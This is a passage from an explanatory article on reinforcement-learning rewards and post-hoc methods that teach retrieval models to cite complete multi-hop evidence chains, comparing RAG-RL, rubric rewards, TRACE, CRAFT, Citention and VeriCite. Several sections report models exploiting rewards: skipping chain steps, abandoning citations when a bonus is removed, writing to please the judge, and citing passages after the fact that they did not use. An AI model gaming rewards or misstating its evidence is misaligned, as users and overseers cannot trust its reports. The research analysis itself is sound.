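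The judge also compared each claim with one page at a time, so it could reject a claim that combined facts from several pages. A longer search gives a model more chances to write such claims.

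## Training and correcting models to cite the whole chain

A developer can train a model to cite more of the chain, or correct its citations afterwards without retraining it. Recent training methods mostly use reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same question, a program gives each a score, called a reward, and training makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. The model learns whatever raises the reward, so whether it learns to cite the whole chain depends on how the reward formula scores incomplete citations.

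### Paying for each correct citation

The method that Huang and colleagues call RAG-RL adds up three rewards. The answer reward is 5 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. The citation reward is:

citation reward = 5 × citation recall − 2 × number of wrong citations

The format reward is smaller and goes to responses that follow the required template. A response that breaks the template earns nothing for its answer or its citations. Leaving out the format reward, these are the scores for some responses to the question about Floris de Voogd:

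| Answer | Passages cited | Answer reward | Citation reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry I, Duke of Brabant | Floris, Matilda | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Henry I, Duke of Brabant | Floris, Matilda, one distractor | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Henry I, Duke of Brabant | Matilda | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Henry I, Duke of Brabant | Matilda, one distractor | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Henry I | Floris, Matilda | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Floris IV, Count of Holland | Floris, Matilda | 0 | 5 | 5 |

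The citation reward doesn't depend on the answer, so the wrong answer in the last row still earns half of the maximum. The penalty stops the model from citing everything. If it cited all 20 passages supplied with a two-hop MuSiQue question, it would earn 5 for recall and lose 36.

The penalty also determines how sure the model should be before it cites a doubtful passage. Suppose a question has *n* gold passages, and the passage in doubt is one of them with probability *p*. If it is gold, citing it raises recall by 1/*n* and the reward by 5/*n*. If it isn't, citing it costs 2. Citing therefore raises the expected reward when:

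5*p*/*n* > 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2*n*/(2*n* + 5)

That is 0.44 for two gold passages, 0.55 for three and 0.62 for four.

The threshold is lower for citation F1. If a model has already cited *c* passages, *m* of them gold, one more citation raises the expected F1 when *p* is above *m*/(*c* + *n*), which is half of the current F1. A model that has cited three of four gold passages and nothing else raises its expected F1 by adding a fourth citation if *p* is above 0.43. At *p* = 0.5, the fourth citation would raise its expected F1 but lower its expected reward.

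The formula suggests that the rising threshold makes a model more cautious on longer chains, but Huang and colleagues did not test this. They saw no significant change when they adjusted the constants slightly, but they don't report varying the penalty with chain length. A penalty of 4/*n* instead of 2 would keep the threshold at 0.44 for every question.

### Starting with easy questions

Huang and colleagues also varied how many distractors came with the training questions. In their best arrangement for MuSiQue, half of the 5,000 questions came with almost no distractors (one for a two-hop question and none for a longer one), and the other half came with the full set. The table compares this with other ways of training Qwen2.5-7B, all tested with the full set of distractors:

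| Distractors in training | Rewards | Answer F1 | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 25.9 | 25.4 |
| All, throughout | All three | 40.9 | 53.1 |
| Gradually more | All three | 44.7 | 59.8 |
| Almost none, then all | All three | 47.2 | 64.5 |
| All, throughout | Format only | 38.0 | 36.4 |
| Almost none, then all | Format only | 41.3 | 42.2 |

Their explanation is that easy questions let the model learn how to cite before it has to search through distractors. The reward formula suggests that easy questions may also break the untrained model's habit of citing too few passages. On an easy question with three or four hops, a model can earn the full citation reward by listing every title it sees, and doing the same on an easy two-hop question earns 3 out of 5.

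The order of the questions may matter less than including easy ones. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the questions from the gradual version, the harmonic joint score fell only from 51.14 to 51.07. They did not report shuffling the version that jumps from easy to hard. The jump isn't always the better choice, since on 2WikiMultiHopQA the gradual version had a citation F1 of 83.2, against 76.4 for the jump.

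The last row of the table shows the effect of training with only the format reward, which doesn't depend on whether the answer or citations are right. This training still raised answer F1 from 25.9 to 41.3, which is 72% of the gain from the full set of rewards, but it achieved only 43% of the gain for citations. Much of the apparent improvement in multi-hop answering therefore came from the model learning to use the template, while more than half of the improvement in citations needed a reward for content. The comparison removes the answer and citation rewards together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

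Huang and colleagues looked separately at the MuSiQue questions that the untrained model had failed to answer exactly in repeated attempts. On these, the best trained model had an answer F1 of only 22.9 but a citation F1 of 58.5. On the questions that the untrained model could answer, its answer F1 was 71.7 and its citation F1 was 67.4. Training had taught the model to find most of the right passages even where it still couldn't draw the right conclusion from them, as one would expect from a reward that gives credit for citations whether or not the answer is right. Part of the rise in average citation F1 therefore came from questions with wrong answers, so the average overstates how much citations improved for right answers.

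Reinforcement learning may not be necessary for most of this improvement. Huang and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good examples. They generated eight responses to each question and kept only the correct ones. With the full set of distractors throughout, supervised fine-tuning reached a citation F1 of 63.3, close to the best result and ten points higher than reinforcement learning on questions of the same difficulty. Its answer F1 was 42.8, lower than the best. With the easy-then-hard mix, its citation F1 was only 38.4. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of good responses to the hardest questions, but that is hard to reconcile with the success of training on those questions alone.

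A longer run on about 20,000 questions raised the best citation F1 to 69.3, but the score was still a third lower on four-hop questions than on two-hop questions.

### Paying for facts that connect

A gold list exists only for datasets that someone has annotated. For agents that search the web, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, propose Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, which use a language model to check the chain one fact at a time. The question about Billy Giles shows how this works:

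1. Before training, a language model splits the question into single facts, with placeholders for the things the agent has to find: Billy Giles died in E1, E1 is in E2, and E2 uses the currency E0. E0 is the final answer.
2. After the agent responds, a judge model checks whether the response names each placeholder. A fact stays in the running only if the response names everything in it.
3. A program collects the text of the cited pages, up to a limit of 20, and the judge checks whether that text supports each remaining fact.
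4. Starting from the final answer, the program moves from one supported fact to the next through the names they share. Only the facts it can reach count.

The reward is the number of facts reached divided by the total. Suppose an agent names Belfast, Northern Ireland and the pound sterling but cites pages for only the first and last of the three facts. The judge accepts both, but the first, about Giles's death, mentions Belfast, while the last, about the currency, mentions Northern Ireland. Without the middle fact to connect them, the program reaches only the currency fact, so the reward is 0.33. With one gold passage per fact, citation F1 would be 0.80.

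Splitting the question also makes judging easier, because the judge never has to link two passages itself. When Zhang and colleagues checked 164 of the judge's verdicts on cited evidence by hand, they agreed with 95.1%. Those verdicts came from only ten responses, so the figure is approximate.

The agent earns this reward only if its final answer is right:

total reward = 0.7 × answer + 0.3 × answer × (chain reward ÷ best chain reward in the group)

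Here "answer" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with no supported facts gets 0.7, a right answer with the best chain in its group gets 1, and a wrong answer gets 0 regardless of its citations.

This condition exists because training compares responses within a group. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so only relative differences matter. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a hard question. Five run past the length limit and earn 0, and three give wrong answers with equally good citations. If each of those three earned 0.3 for its citations, it would be 1.29 standard deviations above average. Three right answers worth 1 each, alongside five failures, would be equally far above average, so training would reinforce the wrong answers as strongly as right ones.

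Zhang and colleagues tried giving a 4-billion-parameter model the chain reward on every attempt. Its accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions that agents answer by searching the web, was 13.3%, compared with 17.5% when only right answers received the chain reward. The model had scored 14.1% before any reinforcement learning. RAG-RL also rewards citations on wrong answers and still improved its model's answers, perhaps because that model read a fixed set of passages and was right often enough for training to favor right answers. Huang and colleagues did not test rewarding citations only on right answers, which might have worked better for them too.

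If every attempt leaves out the same fact, dividing by the best chain in the group still gives the best attempt the full reward, so the model isn't penalized for the omission. This could matter for early hops, which models tend to omit consistently.

### Shortcuts learned from rewarding answers alone

Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter agent with the chain reward and compared it with one rewarded only for right answers. The lower three rows of the table come from a subset of BrowseComp questions that all three agents solved. These questions averaged 10.1 facts each.

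| | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarded for answers | Rewarded for answers and chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp accuracy, 64,000-token limit | 12.2% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| BrowseComp accuracy, 128,000-token limit | 20.5% | 18.9% | 24.8% |
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Facts supported by cited pages | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Supported facts connected to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

Rewarding the agent only for its answers improved its performance at the 64,000-token limit used in training, but at 128,000 tokens it did slightly worse than before training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. As training went on, this agent made fewer searches and tended to work from the last few clues in a question without checking the others. The agent trained with the chain reward searched more as training went on, so it could use the higher limit.

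One training question asks which body took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The chain leading to the road starts with a charity that supports three health organisations, then passes through a hospital, the city of Kingston in Ontario, a bus station and a highway. The agent rewarded for answers considered Ottawa and St. Paul as the city, then skipped that part of the chain. It correctly answered the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, but cited only the pages about the highway and the road. The other agent identified the charity, the hospital and the city and cited sources for them. Like an answer that cites Matilda without Floris, the first response leaves the reader without sources for part of the chain.

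The same shortcut failed on a BrowseComp question about a spy who had helped a journalist research a novel. The agent rewarded for answers never identified the spy, settled on a well-known American columnist and answered "American". The agent with the chain reward identified the spy and correctly answered "Australian", but its evidence didn't fully match the question. In the question, the spy's husband blew his cover to a group of foreign officers, while the cited source, as the agent noted, describes an old acquaintance. Zhang and colleagues still label the question "fully solved".

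The table shows the overall improvement in citations better than these selected cases do. The share of facts with connected support was 45% before reinforcement learning, 40% after training on answers and 51% with the chain reward. The chain reward therefore made up the loss and added six percentage points, but nearly half of the facts still lacked connected support on questions that the agent had solved. The agent was also trained on this measure, so part of the gain may come from writing in a way that scores well with the judge.

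Each part of the method contributed to accuracy. Without the connection check, the smaller model's BrowseComp score fell from 17.5% to 15.1%, because the model learned to name things that fitted individual facts but were unrelated to its answer. The best chain reward weight tested was 0.3, while 0.1 gave a score of 13.0% and 0.5 gave 17.0%.

### Paying extra for an exact set

*Towards Transparent RAG* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, a method that again uses fixed passages and gold lists. The model must list the passages it considers useful, reason from them, and then answer. The citation reward has three levels: 1 if the list matches the gold list exactly, 0.5 if they partly overlap, and 0 if they don't overlap. The format and the answer can each add 1 point. If all three are perfect, the response receives a bonus of 10.

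This reward is much harsher on a partial chain than the others are. The table compares them on the question about Floris, assuming each response names Matilda and follows the required format. The RAG-RL column leaves out the format reward, and the last column assumes another attempt in the group has a complete chain.

| Response | RAG-RL | TRACE | Citation-aware Rubric Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
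| Right answer, both gold passages | 10 | 13 | 1 |
| Right answer, only Matilda's passage | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.85 |
| Wrong answer, both gold passages | 5 | 2 | 0 |

A right answer with half of its evidence receives 75% of the maximum under RAG-RL, 85% under the rubric method and 19% under TRACE. The levels are crude, since citing one of four gold passages scores the same 0.5 as citing three or citing every passage supplied. However, the threshold for citing a doubtful passage no longer rises with the length of the chain. A model that is sure of its other citations should add the doubtful one whenever it is more likely than not to be gold.

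CRAFT, described in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), rewards citations on the same three levels, and also rewards format and an exactly matching answer. Its model writes a plan, a list of passages, its reasoning and then the answer. A judge model checks, yes or no, whether the reasoning follows the plan, whether it cites only listed passages, whether the answer follows from the reasoning, and whether the cited passages support the claims. The share of yes answers is the fourth reward.

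Both methods improved Qwen2.5-7B on all three datasets. Each cell gives the percentage before and after training:

| Measure | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE: answer exact match | 48.4 → 62.8 | 33.4 → 66.0 | 25.2 → 40.0 |
| TRACE: citation score | 68.3 → 91.3 | 67.3 → 90.8 | 48.4 → 59.5 |
| CRAFT: answer exact match | 56.5 → 64.1 | 57.9 → 78.2 | 35.8 → 53.1 |
| CRAFT: judge's overall verdict | 83.3 → 96.3 | 76.9 → 96.8 | 58.5 → 83.9 |

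The two methods started from different scores because their prompts and test questions differed, so the table can't show which is better.

TRACE's citation score is the average of the three levels, so a model could score 50 by citing one gold passage every time and never a complete set. The trained model scored 59.5 on MuSiQue, which means it cited exactly the gold set on between 19% and 60% of questions. On HotpotQA it scored 91.3, which means it did so on between 83% and 91%. TRACE clearly taught the model to cite whole two-hop chains, but the evidence for longer chains is much weaker.

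CRAFT's judge decides whether a response is consistent and whether the passages support it, not whether its answer matches the reference. Assuming the judge scored every response, at least 31% of the MuSiQue responses passed without an answer that exactly matched the reference. Some of those answers were probably correct but worded differently.

### Whether better grounding costs accuracy

Neither method shows a loss of answer accuracy from training a model to satisfy several rewards. The cleanest comparison comes from versions of CRAFT that Liu and colleagues trained with parts of the response removed. The full version differs from the one without the list of passages only in that list and the checks and rewards tied to it. With the list, exact match was higher by 0.3 points on HotpotQA, 1.3 on MuSiQue and 1.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. These gains suggest that citing does not reduce accuracy,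 but they are too small to be strong evidence that it improves it.

A version that wrote only an answer scored much lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA, with an exact match of 60.3% compared with 78.2%. But that version also left out the reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that citations caused the difference.

The judge's reward added little. Without it, the verdict on MuSiQue still rose from 58.5% to 82.0%, compared with 83.9% when the reward was included. Across the datasets and response formats, the reward added 1.6 to 2.0 points to exact match and 1.5 to 2.3 to the verdict. Liu and colleagues used the same judge for training and evaluation, which could inflate the gain in the verdict but not in exact match. They had two people label 500 MuSiQue responses, and the judge agreed with them on 93% of the individual checks.

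Ren and colleagues similarly found that TRACE was more accurate than a version rewarded only for format and right answers, with an average exact match of 56.3% against 49.5%. They also changed the response template and part of the training algorithm, so the citation reward may explain only some of the difference.

When they removed the bonus from the reward, exact match on HotpotQA rose from 58.4% to 60.4% during training, while the citation score fell from 86.2 to 13.6. A developer who tracked only the answers would have missed this decline. By the end of training, at most about 27% of responses could have cited even one gold passage.

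Ren and colleagues conclude that the bonus prevents shortcuts. They may be right, but the ordinary citation reward was still in place, so the model lost reward it had already learned to obtain. Unstable training could also have caused the collapse, and they report only one such run. With the bonus, the model reached 62.8% exact match, so it could answer well without abandoning citations.

Model size limits what these rewards can teach. A CRAFT model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to follow the format almost perfectly, but answered none of the MuSiQue questions exactly right. Its citation reward during training was 0.48, about what a model would get if its citations always overlapped with the gold list but never matched it exactly.

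### Correcting citations without retraining the model

Training isn't possible for every model, and a developer may not want to risk changing its other abilities. Citention, the correction method from Buchmann and Gurevych, leaves the model and its answer alone and gives every supplied passage a new score for how likely it is to be evidence. The score combines three sources:

- **Generated citations.** If the model cited the passage, this score is the probability with which it wrote that citation. Otherwise it is zero.
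- **Attention.** A language model gives numerical weights to earlier text as it produces each word. This score adds up the weights that run from the words of the answer to the words of the passage. Some of the model's internal components, called attention heads, are better guides to evidence than others, so two of the three versions of this score choose or weight them using training examples.
- **Retrieval.** BM25 and Dragon score how well the passage matches the question and answer together.

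A formula multiplies each of a passage's scores by a weight and adds the results, and the passages with the highest totals become the citations. Buchmann and Gurevych fit the weights on questions with known evidence, so the method still needs labelled examples, but it takes far less computing than retraining the model.

Retrieval and attention help recover different missing citations. The attention score starts from the words of the answer, so it favours the last hop. The retrieval score also uses the question, which names Floris, so it can find his passage as well. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on MuSiQue, attention improved recall most for the last passage in the chain, while Dragon was the strongest single method for earlier ones.

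The table gives filtered recall on MuSiQue:

| Model | Generated citations | Dragon alone | Generated and retrieval | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 71.8% | 77.2% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.1% | 71.9% | 75.4% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0% | 74.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.1% | 73.8% | 84.6% | 85.4% |

Most of the improvement came from adding retrieval. Using attention contributed another 0.8 to 3.7 points, which may not be worth the effort for some developers. It also requires access to the model's internal values, which companies that sell access to closed models don't provide.

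The gains look larger than a deployed system would achieve. Citention always returns one passage more than the number of gold passages, which in effect gives it the length of each chain. A model that writes its own citations has to decide when to stop, and its main error is stopping too early. Filtered recall also does not penalize the extra passage, which would limit citation F1 on a two-hop question to at most 0.80. A fairer test would let the method choose the number of citations, for instance by keeping every passage that scores above a fixed threshold.

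Another approach checks the model's statements before the final response is written. In *VeriCite* (2025), Qian, Fan and colleagues have the model draft an answer with citations, and an inference model discards any statement that its cited passages don't entail. The model also reads each passage separately and writes down what it contributes, and the inference model checks these statements too. The model then combines the statements that pass, with their citations attached, into a final answer.

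On MuSiQue, this raised an entailment-based citation F1 for all five models tested. The gains ranged from 4 points for Llama3-8B (17.3 to 21.3) to 17 points for Qwen2.5-7B (21.8 to 38.9). The share of questions answered correctly rose for three models and fell for two, with the largest drop for Llama3-8B, from 12.2% to 8.4%. The scores are low partly because the models read only five retrieved passages, which may not have included the whole chain.

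Reading each passage separately works poorly for multi-hop questions. A model asked to identify Floris's maternal grandfather may reject Floris's passage if it sees only that passage, because the grandfather isn't mentioned there. Qian and colleagues themselves suspect that this step works less well when an answer depends on several passages. A correction method for chains would work better if it passed along the intermediate answer, so that the model read Matilda's passage knowing that she was Floris's mother.

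### Whether trained models use the passages they cite

Every reward described here depends on the finished response, so a model can earn the full reward for citing passages it didn't need. An agent that remembers Floris's mother was Matilda can name her, search for a page that confirms it, and pass every check in the rubric method. TRACE and CRAFT require the model to list its passages before it answers, which prevents it from choosing citations to fit an answer it has already written. But it could still have the answer in its parametric memory and pick passages that match. Liu and colleagues say their measure of faithfulness concerns the written response, not the computation behind it.

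The attention weights in Citention don't record how the model reached its answer. For models that reason before answering, Buchmann and Gurevych got better citations when they hid the reasoning before measuring attention. The resulting weights help find evidence, but they come from a different input than the one that produced the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan found no reliable improvement in post-rationalisation among search agents that other researchers had trained to give right answers. Rewarding citations might work better, but none of these papers reports a test that would show it. RAG-RL, TRACE and CRAFT all trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the model Khan and Bhuyan tested by planting words in uncited passages, so a researcher could run the same test on the original and trained versions. If citation F1 rose but the planted words still changed as many citations, training would have improved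 the list of citations without making it a better record of what the model used.
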